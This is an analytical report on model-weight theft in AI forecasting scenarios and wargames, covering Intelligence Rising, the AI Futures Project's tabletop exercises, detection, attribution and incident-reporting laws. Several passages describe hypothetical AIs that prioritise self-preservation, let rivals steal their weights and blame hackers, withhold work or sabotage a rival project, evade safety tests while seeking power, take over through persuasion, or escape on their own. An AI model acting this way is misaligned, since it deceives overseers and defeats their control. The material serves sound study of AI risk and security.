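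| *Superintelligence Strategy* | all the time | any rival power | information, access for sabotage | each side expects spying | sabotage, possibly air strikes | makes deterrence possible |
| AI Futures Project, first theft | January–April 2027 | China | Agent-2 | yes | government staff in three companies | DeepCent becomes a serious competitor |
| AI Futures Project, second theft | early October 2027 | China, with Agent-4's help | Agent-4 | no, only a sudden Chinese advance | merge American projects | China leads, then Agent-4 spreads worldwide |
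| Plan A (*AI 2040 Transparency Plan*) | a standing risk from 2029 | a secret national project | weights, since algorithms are public | auditors and public logs | upload limit set in advance | a secret project speeds up |

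## Intelligence Rising: theft in 43 games

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing exercise about the development of advanced AI. Unlike in a written scenario, where the writer decides that China steals a model, the players choose whether to attempt a theft, and dice help decide whether it works. Three people who ran 43 of these games recalled the theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets as one of the most common events. Players seem to find theft an obvious move, but the rules also make it easy.

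### How the game works

Shahar Avin, a researcher at the Cambridge research centre CSER, had the idea for Intelligence Rising after taking part in a three-person role-play about AI in 2017. He and his collaborators turned it into a structured game two years later. There are usually four teams: the governments of the United States and China, and one technology company from each country, such as Alphabet and Tencent. A session takes about four hours, according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising* page. Each turn covers two years, and a game often covers ten to fourteen years.

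The teams negotiate, then choose their moves without knowing the others' choices. Under the rules in *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of slides for new players, a team takes two actions a turn and must make at least one of them public. The other can be secret, and the facilitator then works out its result in private. An action can be almost anything a government or company might do, such as passing a law, poaching researchers, blockading Taiwan or hacking a rival.

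Each team also assigns its researchers to projects on a technology tree, a chart of which discoveries depend on which others. In the version most of these games used, the tree has one branch for language and models of the world, and another for AI that learns by acting in increasingly complex environments. Transformative AI is at the fourth and highest level, and can be either AGI or a broad set of AI services. Teams can also do this research in secret.

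Four numbers measure a team's strength: soft power, hard power, cyber power and budget. A team uses cyber power to hack others and to defend itself. The facilitator settles uncertain actions by rolling several six-sided dice, with a 5 or 6 counting as a success.

A team wins if it safely develops transformative AI, or if it stays three points ahead of everyone else in one of the four powers for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero, or if any team develops transformative AI without enough safety research.

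Gruetzemacher and colleagues treat the research secrets stolen in the game as equivalent to model weights. The distinction matters less when a turn lasts two years, because a thief has time to train a new model with the stolen methods. In AI 2027, only eight months pass between the theft and the committee's vote on Agent-4, so stealing a finished model matters much more.

### What three facilitators remembered

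The study covers almost 200 hours of games played from September 2020 to July 2024. Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher ran the games, sometimes together. Alexander Saeri, the fourth author, had not run any and led the effort to collect what the other three had learned.

The team agreed on three questions, including which storylines, strategies and behavior kept recurring. Saeri gave the facilitators written records of the games they had each run, to refresh their memories. Each facilitator listed his answers separately, and then the three met to sort them into groups on a virtual board. They ended up with twelve groups of recurring events, the first being espionage and cyberwarfare.

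After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form describing the main events and rating each of eleven themes, including espionage and cyber operations, but facilitators did this for only 17 of the 43 games. They had also written reports for clients after about a quarter of the games, but for many of the others they must have relied mostly on memory.

They remembered governments, and quite often companies, hacking their rivals from the early turns onward to steal research or sabotage it. Some used older methods, such as bribing employees. Thefts late in the game often surprised the victims. A team that had done everything else well could lose its advantage because it had neglected security.

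Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't report how many games included a theft or how many attempts failed. The 17 forms could have supplied a rough count. Without one, "one of the most common things" could mean that thefts happened in nearly every game, or that they happened in perhaps half and the facilitators remembered them well.

### A theft on the last turn

The pattern most like AI 2027 comes late in the game, when one bloc leads in AI research and the other in cyber power. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found this surprisingly common. American companies usually have an advantage in research talent, while China can build cyber power in secret or gain it by nationalizing its technology company. A team behind in research also has good reason to invest in hacking, since a large enough lead in cyber power wins the game by itself.

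As the leading bloc approaches transformative AI, the other tries to steal its research. The leading company and its government can use an action to pool their cyber power for defense, but the defense can still fail on a dice roll. If the theft succeeds during the final turn, the race is suddenly even and the players have very little time to react.

In this invented example, it is the fifth turn and Alphabet is about to attempt AGI. China has a cyber power of 5, the United States has 3 and Alphabet has 2. China publicly proposes a treaty on AI safety and secretly orders the theft of Alphabet's research. The slides don't explain how to settle a contested hack, so this example uses an assumed rule in which each side rolls one die per point of cyber power and the attacker needs more successes than the defender.

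Alphabet defends alone: 5 dice against 2, about a 65 percent chance of theft

Alphabet and the United States pool their power: 5 dice against 5, about 37 percent

Pooling would help a lot, but the American team is worried about an election and Alphabet wants to recruit more researchers, so neither spends an action on defense. China rolls two successes and Alphabet rolls one. The facilitator quietly tells China that it has the research. When Alphabet announces that it is ready to deploy AGI, China announces that it is too.

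In the real games, some teams responded to such thefts with cyber or military attacks, and others opened hurried negotiations. Sometimes nobody responded, and both blocs went on to deploy transformative AI.

In this example, suppose both go ahead. The facilitator has to determine separately whether each system is safe, and a single unsafe one is enough to ruin the outcome. If each has a 70 percent chance of being safe, the chance that both are safe is:

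0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent

The theft added a second system that could go wrong. The calculation treats the two systems as independent, which is doubtful because one side stole its research from the other. If they shared flaws, the true chance would be closer to 70 percent.

### Why theft is so easy in the game

How often theft occurs in an exercise depends on what its rules and facilitators allow. In Intelligence Rising, a team can plan and carry out a hack within a turn, using one action. The game has no upload limits, and players don't have to consider how large a model is. In AI 2027, by contrast, China spends years placing spies inside OpenBrain, and its thieves need fast connections out of the datacenter.

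Four teams with up to one secret action each have 20 secret actions between them over five turns. Suppose that they use just four of these to try to steal research. The chance that at least one attempt works depends heavily on the odds that the facilitator sets:

10 percent per attempt: 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34 percent

20 percent per attempt: 1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59 percent

40 percent per attempt: 1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 87 percent

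A facilitator who thinks AI companies have weak security could therefore see a theft in most games, while one who thinks they have good security might see a theft in a third of them, and neither result would be evidence of how secure the companies are.

The players would probably attempt some thefts under any rules. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) described more than 30 earlier events, most of them free-form games with no numbers for cyber power. Players in those games already spied on their rivals for information, and the facilitator decided whether it worked, sometimes using random numbers. The designers also encouraged players to be a little adventurous, suggesting that about one action in ten should be something they thought only 10 percent likely.

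Players also take more risks because they know the game will end after an afternoon and four to six turns. A team caught stealing on the last turn doesn't face ten years of diplomatic consequences, and a team that is behind has nothing to gain by waiting. Real governments expect to deal with each other again. The game is more realistic in this respect if leaders come to believe that the first country with transformative AI will dominate all the others, because they might then treat the race as having a final turn.

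Most of the players also knew the subject. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Players were mostly in Europe and North America, and many groups heard about the game by word of mouth. People who have read about weak security at AI companies are more likely to think of stealing from one.

The three facilitators designed and ran the game, helped write the study, and compared notes between games, so the 43 games are not independent tests. One stated purpose of the exercise is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI.

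An assumption in the rules can still be correct. The designers made AI progress in the game faster than their own median forecasts, partly so that the world's politics would still look familiar by the end. Real progress was closer to the game's pace than they had expected. They may also be right that security is weak, but they built that assumption into the game.

Their best argument for taking theft seriously is a historical comparison that doesn't depend on the games. They compare the theft of advanced AI research to Nazi Germany seizing Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, two main sites of the American atomic bomb project, in 1944. Germany had no way of getting an army there, but a thief today needs only information, which can cross a border without one. They therefore consider an equivalent success plausible and arguably likely.

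### What players do about it

The games are more useful for studying how people respond to a theft. Avin and colleagues cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on predicting decisions in conflicts. Both experts and novices did badly when they tried to imagine being in the other side's position. Groups that acted out the conflict predicted the real decisions much more accurately. Role-play can therefore provide some evidence about what a president might do after a theft, though not about whether the hackers will get past a company's defenses.

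The most worrying result is that no team ever chose to delay deploying transformative AI because of safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost every game. Many of these players already knew about AI risks, and those playing companies had often spent earlier turns telling governments how important safety was. In AI 2027, by comparison, four of the ten committee members vote to stop using Agent-4 even in the race ending. The rules may explain part of the difference, since a team that delays on the last turn may not get another chance to deploy.

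Late agreements also did badly. In the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or develop transformative AI together, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it was complying, and usually at least one was cheating. Outcomes were better when the players recognized the danger early, spent years building trust and agreed on strict ways to check compliance. A theft on the last turn leaves no time for this, even if it persuades both sides that they need a deal.

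In one online game, according to the players' own accounts, the person playing China recopied a draft treaty in a rush and left out a promise not to hack. The American player signed without noticing, and China kept building its cyber power. When Alphabet broke the treaty by starting work toward AGI, China could have tried to steal the company's research, but instead it used its cyber power together with a military strike to stop the company. The United States retaliated with nuclear weapons.

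One of the American players wrote afterward that letting another team win would have been better than everybody losing. He had realized this during the game, but felt he shouldn't act on it because the session was meant to be fun and competitive. Real leaders presumably wouldn't take risks for that reason, though they have others. The facilitators became much more worried about war after running their games, and they now rank a failure to protect AI research among the most likely causes of war late in an AI race. Their players' willingness to escalate is fairly weak evidence for this, because launching a missile in a game has no real consequences.

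The games also give some support to the idea that governments would get involved without a theft like the one that brings government staff into OpenBrain in AI 2027. General rivalry with China was often enough to bring a government and its companies together. The Chinese government and its technology company usually behaved as a single team from the start, although the rules kept them separate. The American government often set up joint projects with companies by the middle of the game and sometimes tried to nationalize one near the end. Full nationalization was harder for the Americans, partly because the facilitators made them overcome opposition in Congress or a legal challenge.

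It is less clear how well the players represented China. Most came from Europe or the United States, and they were more comfortable playing Western leaders. They usually portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about safety as the American one. Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubt that a confident performance is necessarily accurate. They found that even Americans struggled to switch quickly between playing presidents of opposing parties.

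A more controlled exercise could show more about how players respond to theft. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention a type of policy game that varies the conditions to see how people's decisions change. Some groups could begin with the same theft, with half of them learning of it immediately and the other half after a year. Other groups could play without a theft. If the groups that had lost their weights were much less willing to pause, that would support one of the main claims in AI 2027, although the players would still need to believe the game might continue after their decision.

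### Later versions and evaluations

In 2023 the designers added a policy tree, which sets out options for governing advanced AI much as the technology tree sets out discoveries. They excluded games that used it from the study. The policy tree could change how players respond to a theft, because the study found that players on government teams often struggled to think of effective policies and reacted to problems late.

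The teams have also changed, and by March 2025 the companies could include OpenAI and DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*. The original choice of companies had become dated because the game concentrated on giants such as Alphabet while smaller firms were building many of the best models. Gruetzemacher told Axios that changes of power in the United States had a large effect on the race.

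A 2026 documentary, also called *Intelligence Rising*, shows a more elaborate version of the game. Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that runs the game, helped to develop three "high-stakes" wargames as part of the film project, according to its *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2024). The cast includes the retired American general Stanley McChrystal and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, according to SXSW London's *Intelligence Rising*. Such experienced people may make more realistic decisions than students do, but they were also performing for an audience. In a review of the film, also titled *Intelligence Rising*, Rubashevska (2026) objects that they always knew the cameras were on them, and finds the setup overwhelmingly Western.

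The designers have also surveyed players before and after games to see whether playing changes their views. As of April 2024, Technology Strategy Roleplay had run about 50 games but had not formally published the results, and in 2025 Gruetzemacher and colleagues still described that work as forthcoming. The surveys could show whether the game makes people more worried about theft. Facilitators would need to record every attempt, the odds they gave it and how the other teams responded to find out how often players steal and what they do next.

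## The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises

Unlike Intelligence Rising, the AI Futures Project's exercise usually starts with China already holding stolen model weights, and the players spend the session dealing with the consequences.

### How a session works

A session lasts about four hours and has 8 to 14 players. They take the roles of the US president, the leading American AI company, China, the AI safety community and the AIs themselves. Some sessions also have roles for Europe or the press. In a session attended by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, one player acted as the president's chief of staff and another represented the whole AI safety community.

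The fullest description of the rules is in *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, which the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance published to announce a 2026 session. Each player does what their character would realistically do, given that character's knowledge and incentives. The facilitator plays "Reality", acting for everyone else in the world and deciding whether contested actions work. When the result is uncertain, the facilitator rolls dice.

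The AIs' goals are set at random. The person playing the AIs learns what they are, but the other players may not. The possibilities include goals that match human values, goals that conflict with them, and mixtures. In one game the American AI was aligned, but whenever the Western players tried to get more work out of it, it announced that it was holding back. They were horrified because they assumed it was misaligned.

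Turns usually last about 30 minutes and cover one to three months. A four-hour game fits at most eight turns, so it covers no more than two years. In AI 2027, the thieves finish in under two hours and the United States retaliates within the month, so both events would fit into a single turn. Players can explore how a government responds to a theft, but they can't learn much from the exercise about how quickly a company needs to notice one.

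### Why the weights are already gone

The game opens in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has copied it. The AI Futures Project starts there because it considers this the last point in the scenario that is "anywhere close to a robust prediction". The group thinks governments are unlikely to intervene in a major way before someone automates the work of a research engineer. It also thinks no AI company will soon be secure enough to stop China from copying its models, and that the race is getting closer. After April 2027, it expects governments to consider extreme moves, which the game is meant to explore.

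The claim about security is reasonable, since outside reviewers still put the leading companies at or below SL3 in December 2026. But weak security only means that China could steal the model. The opening also requires China to have made a serious attempt in time. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that such an attempt would succeed, and a 70 percent chance that China makes one by April:

0.9 × 0.7 = 63 percent

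Under these invented numbers, the theft has probably happened, but the chance that it hasn't is still more than one in three.

Taken literally, the opening also gives China more than AI 2027 does. In the scenario, China steals Agent-2 but never gets the weights of its successor Agent-3, the superhuman coder. In the exercise, both sides start with the same superhuman coder and differ mainly in how many chips they have to run it on. That should make the players representing the United States more nervous than their counterparts in the story.

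Since the theft is built into the games, they can only show what people tend to do afterward. The AI Futures Project reports that every game includes cyberattacks, that China sometimes invades Taiwan, and that a few games have ended in a world war. It doesn't report how many of the cyberattacks were attempts to steal another model, or who launched them.

### Playing the AI, and playing OpenAI

Adler published his account of the exercise in June 2025. A dozen people took part, and AI progressed at the pace described in AI 2027. Adler played the AI, and his dice roll went badly for the humans. His character would put preserving itself ahead of doing right by humanity, though it wasn't evil. It became more capable each round, including at training still more powerful AIs. Adler acknowledged that a real superintelligence would probably make better plans than he could.

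Adler's post on the forum LessWrong doesn't mention any attempt to steal weights or say whether China started with a copy. The goals he drew are still relevant to theft, because an AI that cares most about its own survival has a reason to welcome the theft of its weights. A copy in China would keep running even if the American company shut down the original.

One reader of AI 2027 similarly suggested that Agent-4 could let a competitor steal its weights, then blame the loss on the difficulty of defending against hackers. One of the scenario's authors replied that this had never happened in the group's two dozen or more games, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. He also thought it might be riskier for the AI than trying to influence human politics. The group's 2026 scenario about competing AIs uses the idea anyway.

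An earlier game took place in November 2024, five months before AI 2027 came out. In *AI 92 Behind the Curve*, Mowshowitz (2024) describes playing it at a conference, where two groups tried a version in which AI takes off in 2026. He played Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, until a die roll cost Altman control of a newly combined American AI project. He then had to play Elon Musk, who had won the power struggle. At one point he tried to warn the President about misaligned AI, but she was busy with geopolitics.

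The game ended well, mostly because the AI player had happened to roll very good values for the AIs. Mowshowitz thought a bad roll was far more realistic and would have led to disaster, because the pause the players agreed on at the end was too loose to work. He came away more convinced that people will hand decisions over to AIs they can't check, since anyone who refuses will lose to someone who doesn't.

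He doesn't mention a theft either. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, fear of DeepCent helps to bring American AI projects together. These players also ended up with a combined project, but he doesn't connect it with stolen weights. A close American competitor could create the same pressure to trust the AIs without any theft.

Other sessions raise doubts about how useful a stolen model would be. In one, every AI was misaligned, and they all refused to build much smarter successors because they didn't think they could control them. In another, the Trump administration had taken over the company, and the American AI stopped improving AI until people it trusted were in charge, though it was still willing to sabotage China's project. In AI 2027, DeepCent uses the stolen Agent-2 without any such trouble. If a real stolen model refused to work, the thief would have to retrain it first, and a recovery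 as quick as DeepCent's in the spring of 2027 would be less likely.

### Washington wants a pause, then Beijing does

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, has played two variants in which one government is unusually competent and unusually worried about AI. In the first, which resembled the group's Plan A, that was the US government, which led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, "Optimal China", it was the Chinese government, which considered both an AI-caused catastrophe and American dominance through AI unacceptable. Everyone else behaved roughly as the players expected them to in real life, and the AIs won easily.

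Kwa attributed the difference to bargaining power. If talks failed in the first game, the United States could go back to racing and would probably win, at some risk of an AI takeover. China would therefore accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. It couldn't even persuade economic partners such as Brazil to support its counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the Americans. In the second game, even if China was ahead on safety and spent everything it had on catching up in computing power, it had nothing to offer an American side that was winning and didn't care about takeover risk.

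Kwa doesn't mention a theft in either game, or say whether China started with the weights. If China did have them, the leading model gave it surprisingly little influence. That would fit AI 2027, in which DeepCent soon falls behind again. If China didn't have them, stealing them seems an obvious move, but it might not have produced a deal, because a government that believes a race could kill everyone will have trouble convincing others that it is ready to race.

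These are single games, and luck could explain the difference. If humans won half of all games regardless of which government was worried, they would win the first and lose the second a quarter of the time. The Chinese side may also have played badly. Kokotajlo thought it should have pushed harder for an early deal, and he wanted to try the variant again. China had little time in any case, because the game started only about nine months before superintelligence.

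In "Optimal China", the AIs' goals included following OpenAI's published rules for its models, which put principles such as human rights first and the operator's standing instructions second. During a power struggle inside an American company, it therefore mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write those instructions. Someone who steals a model's weights controls the computers that run the copy, so a model that obeys its operator would obey the thief.

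The AI in this game also sought power, within some ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests did not detect this because they mainly covered flagrant misbehavior, which the AI would have avoided anyway. A thief who relied on similar tests would miss it too.

Kwa concluded that AIs could effectively take over through persuasion well before they were superhuman at it. Every important person would need an AI adviser to keep up, and the AIs could exploit any quarrel between humans. He wasn't sure that real AIs would be so persuasive. But if China were running a stolen copy, versions of the same model could advise both governments during a crisis.

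At one point, missiles without nuclear warheads destroyed enough datacenters to remove much of the world's computing power. Taiwan's factories then mattered even more, because each month's new chips were a larger share of what was left. Suppose that those factories normally add 3 percent to the world's computing power each month. If strikes destroy 60 percent of the total, the same output adds 7.5 percent to the remainder:

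3 ÷ 40 = 7.5 percent

A backup copy of the weights would survive such an attack, and the side that could replace its chips fastest would have the advantage.

### From game to story and back

The team hasn't explained what its early exercises contributed to the theft in AI 2027. Players might have kept trying to steal models until the writers added a theft to the story. But Lifland had written a first draft by early 2024, and the writers could equally have expected a theft from the start and built it into their games. The games would offer some evidence about what people playing China want to do in the first case, but not in the second.

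Since publication, the story has clearly influenced the games. *AI Endgame Simulation Game (ai-2027 Tabletop Exercise)*, by Parzival, advertised a Munich version that copies the AI Futures Project's opening word for word, including the stolen weights. Players take ten-minute turns, each representing one month, in roles such as Xi Jinping, the *New York Times* and a swarm of independent AI agents. Contrary Research has made a game for five teams, set in a world inspired by AI 2027. It has no dice, and an AI game master reads each team's secret decisions and narrates the results.

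The thefts in AI 2027, in the group's exercise and in Munich all come from one forecast, though someone who sees all three might think that three separate groups expect it. The exercises behind AI 2027 add no independent support either, because the scenario's own team designed them.

The games are more independent after the opening, because nobody scripts the players' moves. They can even contradict the scenario, as they did when AIs refused to build their successors. But the players' choices still depend on the roles, the pace of AI progress and the range of AI goals that the organizers set.

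The opening has changed over time:

| Session | When the game is set | Weights already stolen? |
|---|---|---|
| Conference, November 2024 | 2026 | Mowshowitz doesn't say |
| AI Futures Project's standard version | from April 2027 | yes |
| Munich, 2025 | from May 2027 | yes |
| Montréal, 2026 | from January 2028 | not in the announcement |

In the version run by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, the American company has an AI that works like a remote employee and codes as well as the company's best engineers. If China doesn't have a copy at that point, its player has to decide whether to steal one, so the games could provide early evidence of how often people try. The evidence would be imperfect because the organizers recommend AI 2027 as background reading, and the person playing China may well have read how China steals Agent-2 in that scenario.

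### What the games are for, and how many there have been

The AI Futures Project values the exercise mainly as a way to think through how AGI might develop, and says the games have helped its own staff and many participants do this. Those participants have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staffers and journalists. The group doesn't present the results as estimates of how likely a theft or a war is.

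The AI Futures Project also wants to teach the public. In *Help the AI 2027 Team Make an Online AGI Wargame* (2025), it sought a developer for an online version that it hoped millions of people would eventually play. Language models could play the other roles, so the game wouldn't need a facilitator. The team expected the online version to differ greatly from the tabletop version but convey similar ideas.

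Nobody has published a count of the games held since April 2025. The group's AI 2027 website mentions more than 30, at least five more than the roughly 25 that informed the scenario, but some of those five may have preceded its publication. Thirty games with 8 to 14 players each would have 240 to 420 places, which is consistent with the figure of more than 200 participants given by SHRM, an American association for human resources managers, especially if some people played more than once. As of December 2026, the AI Futures Project lists exercises among its managing director's duties but gives no newer total. Local groups can also organize their own games, as the one in Munich did, so even the AI Futures Project may not know how many there have been.

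## Detecting a theft and naming the thief

In AI 2027, OpenBrain notices the theft of Agent-2 on the day it happens, and the White House is sure enough of the culprit to attack DeepCent the same month. Polling by the AI 2027 team suggests discovery could easily take longer. Almost everything the US government does in the story from February onward requires it to know about the theft and to blame the right country.

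### The poll behind the alarm

Ten people at a security workshop considered what would happen if a state stole a leading American model's weights in 2027. On average, they gave a 46.9 percent chance that the US government would find out in under a month. Dean raised this estimate slightly because officials in the scenario watch AI companies more closely than they do now, and assumed that the government would learn of the theft within four weeks.

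The adjustment is small, but it moves the forecast from slightly unlikely to slightly likely, which matters because a scenario can follow only one outcome. The average may also hide a lot of disagreement. All ten might have answered close to 47 percent, or half might have been nearly sure the government would find out and the other half nearly sure it wouldn't. In the story, company leaders tell the White House soon after the alarm, which goes further than the forecast.

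The same ten people gave a 32.8 percent chance that government officials would "intervene urgently to bolster security to SL5 within 6 months" if they learned that China had stolen an AI able to solve every problem in Cybench, a set of hacking problems. The six months could be a deadline for starting the work or for finishing it. Dean seems to have read it as a deadline for finishing, and settled on twelve months instead.

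Multiplying the two averages gives the chance of both a quick discovery and an urgent response:

0.469 × 0.328 ≈ 15 percent

AI 2027 doesn't depend on this whole chain, because its government takes longer to reach SL5. But the calculation assumes that officials who discover a theft also know that China did it, and Dean reports no estimate of how likely that is.

### Blind monitors and an unmistakable culprit

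AI 2027 does not reconcile two parts of its account of the theft. In the main story, Agent-1 raises the alarm, but in a technical note on the method, the thieves either evade the live monitoring by splitting and masking the transfers or switch it off.

Both could be true. The thieves only have to stay unnoticed for two hours, and the note calls their method fast but not covert. They might fool the automatic alarms for that long, after which Agent-1 could find the pattern in the traffic records. Or they might switch off one monitoring system and miss another. The scenario doesn't specify which. If the thieves had also kept Agent-1 from seeing the traffic, OpenBrain might have found only a gap in its records, which would suggest a break-in but not what the thieves took or where they sent it.

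Identifying the thief is also harder than AI 2027 makes it look. In the scenario, the signs of a state-level operation are "unmistakable", but they don't help much in determining which state was responsible. Russia is also trying to steal Agent-2 at the time of the theft, and the thieves route the weights through many channels to disguise where they are going.

Suppose that officials start out thinking China twice as likely as Russia to be responsible. Signs of a skilled state operation are equally likely in either case, so China's share stays at two in three. A month later, spies report that DeepCent has suddenly improved. If this is nine times as likely when China has the weights as when Russia has them, the odds change a lot:

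before the report: 2 to 1, or 67 percent China

after the report: 2 × 9 = 18 to 1, or 95 percent China

These numbers are invented, but the order of events is realistic. DeepCent takes about a month to get Agent-2 running efficiently, so the strongest evidence would arrive after the President had ordered the cyberattacks. The White House could have had better evidence from the start, such as a source in Beijing or a confession from the insider, but the scenario mentions neither.

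### A stolen model during a pause

The theft in Wasil and colleagues' 2024 case comes at a different point than in AI 2027. An American company has a model that seems to speed up its research tenfold, but the company doubts its safeguards and wants to stop development for at least a few months. American intelligence agencies have picked up signs that foreign states know about the model and may be planning to steal it. While the company is still discussing what to do, an insider helps a foreign power steal the weights.

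The thief uses the model to build stronger ones without pausing, and either loses control of them or keeps control and uses them to attack other countries. In AI 2027, the theft becomes an argument against stopping. Here the company has already decided to stop, but its caution achieves little once somebody less cautious has the same model.

Wasil and colleagues mostly suggest ways to detect a theft before it happens. Intelligence agencies could intercept the thieves' communications, and companies or officials might notice clues in public information. After a theft, the US government would have few options except to negotiate with everyone who had a copy.

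Their proposed responses therefore also come early. The government could order a lockdown of the datacenter, warn the suspected attacker through diplomats, or disrupt the attacker's hackers before they strike. It could move the most dangerous research to a national laboratory that requires security clearances and has isolated networks. It could announce in advance that it would treat attempted weight theft as a threat to national security. That announcement would deter only thieves who expected the United States to identify them.

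Even a government that hears about a threat may fail to act on it. Wasil and colleagues describe a junior official who receives a worrying report and doesn't know whom to tell, and a senior one who doesn't see why an AI that speeds up AI research is a security emergency. A theft is easier to explain, though the senior official would still have to understand why the stolen weights mattered.

The paper recommends regular government interviews with AI company employees, a hotline with trained staff, written plans with clear triggers, and drills. It also recommends that the government place auditors inside the companies, as the American nuclear regulator keeps resident inspectors at power plants. The auditors seem the most useful of these measures in a theft, because they could hear about a break-in on the day the company did.

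### Who has to report a theft

When Wasil and colleagues were writing, an executive order by President Biden required developers of the most powerful models to tell the federal government about their training plans, their security measures, their safety test results and who possessed the weights. A theft would arguably have changed who possessed them. But the order had gaps. For example, a company that noticed a dangerous ability outside a formal safety test didn't have to report it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Since then, two large US states and the European Union have introduced their own reporting rules.

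The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Exfiltration of a leading model's weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The theft of Agent-2 hurts nobody in February 2027, so OpenBrain would not have to report it on that ground. The law's 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury doesn't change this, because it applies only to critical safety incidents.

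New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027, a month before the fictional theft. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident once they have good reason to believe one has occurred. A company that fails to report can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. But the law's definition of an incident includes the same condition about death or injury.

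An earlier version of the New York law was broader. It covered events that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, including the compromise or release of model weights, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. A foreign state's theft of Agent-2 would probably have met that test. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says that the final amendment, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, aligned some key definitions with California's. New York's regulator can still consider further reporting requirements, so it might be able to fill the gap without a new law.

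The European rules come closest to covering theft itself. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists exfiltration of model weights as an example. The code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Developers may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, the law behind the code, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

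The AI Act defines a serious incident more narrowly than the code's list does. According to Kennedys' *Comparative overview of reporting requirements under EU data protection and cybersecurity laws*, the definition covers incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. It doesn't list weight theft separately. It is also unclear how far the European rules would apply to a model like Agent-2, because their obligations cover models that companies bring to market and OpenBrain never releases Agent-2.

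| Rules | Does theft alone count? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | no, only if it causes death or injury | 15 days from discovery |
| New York, from January 2027 | no, only if it causes death or injury | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| EU code of practice | yes, if the breach is serious | 5 days |

None of these rules requires a company to tell the White House. California's officials may pass a report on to the federal government, and New York's may share theirs with other agencies. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's leaders tell the White House themselves, though the security requirements in their defense contract could include a duty to report. A real company about to raise money or sell shares might be more tempted to keep a theft quiet.

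The state laws could still help indirectly. Large developers must publish how they protect unreleased weights and send regulators regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a confidential portal where developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents. An employee who knew about a theft could report it there, although officials might decide that the law didn't cover it.

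### RAND's Robot Insurgency

Officials who hear about an attack quickly may still not know whom to blame. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how players behaved in that position in Robot Insurgency, an exercise that RAND ran four times over two months, starting in the spring of 2025. The players acted as the senior officials who advise the President on national security, and the facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Each two-hour session had two turns.

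The exercise opens with a huge cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. The players get no information about who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide.

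The four sessions had 50 players in total. Seventeen were current or former government officials, seven of them from the most senior ranks, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One session consisted entirely of current and former officials, while another had eleven analysts and one government staff member.

In every session, the players tried to work out who was behind the attack, because the best responses to different culprits were incompatible. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deploy forces quickly to prevent a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, the United States would need to work closely with China to lock down networks before the AI spread further.

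The players also suggested steps that would make sense whoever was to blame: strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating datacenters that the attackers might have compromised. In all four sessions, some players wanted the government to invest in faster ways to identify the source of AI attacks. Many noted that most of the necessary experts work for AI companies, so the government might have to rely on them.

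Smith and colleagues studied an attack. A theft would put officials under less pressure because nobody has died, the public may not know, and the company can keep working. Officials could spend several weeks investigating without seeming weak. The players in Robot Insurgency also leaned toward more aggressive action when unsure whether more attacks were coming. After a theft, the comparable worry is that the thief is still inside the company's systems, and closing the connections partly addresses that worry without hurting anyone.

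Here too, the responses to different culprits would conflict. If China stole Agent-2, the President might want to sabotage DeepCent. If a criminal group stole it and planned to sell copies, the United States would want China's help in finding them. If the model had arranged its own escape, both governments would need to search for copies, and OpenBrain would have to stop trusting the original. OpenBrain could close its fast connections, cancel passwords and replace encryption keys in all three cases, but the cyberattacks on DeepCent make sense only if China stole the model.

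The report doesn't say how many players favored each response. Because the designers deliberately left the culprit unknown, the four sessions also can't show how often real officials would face such uncertainty. They do suggest that experienced people would want very different responses depending on who the thief was.

### How long real investigations took

The well-documented SolarWinds intrusion gives an idea of how long it can take to detect hackers and identify them. Russian hackers had broken into SolarWinds, an American company that makes network management software, by September 2019. In the spring of 2020 the company unknowingly sent its customers updates containing a backdoor. The security company FireEye, one of the victims, discovered the operation in December 2020. On January 5, 2021, US agencies announced that the hackers were probably Russian, and in April the White House formally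 blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, imposed sanctions and expelled ten diplomats.

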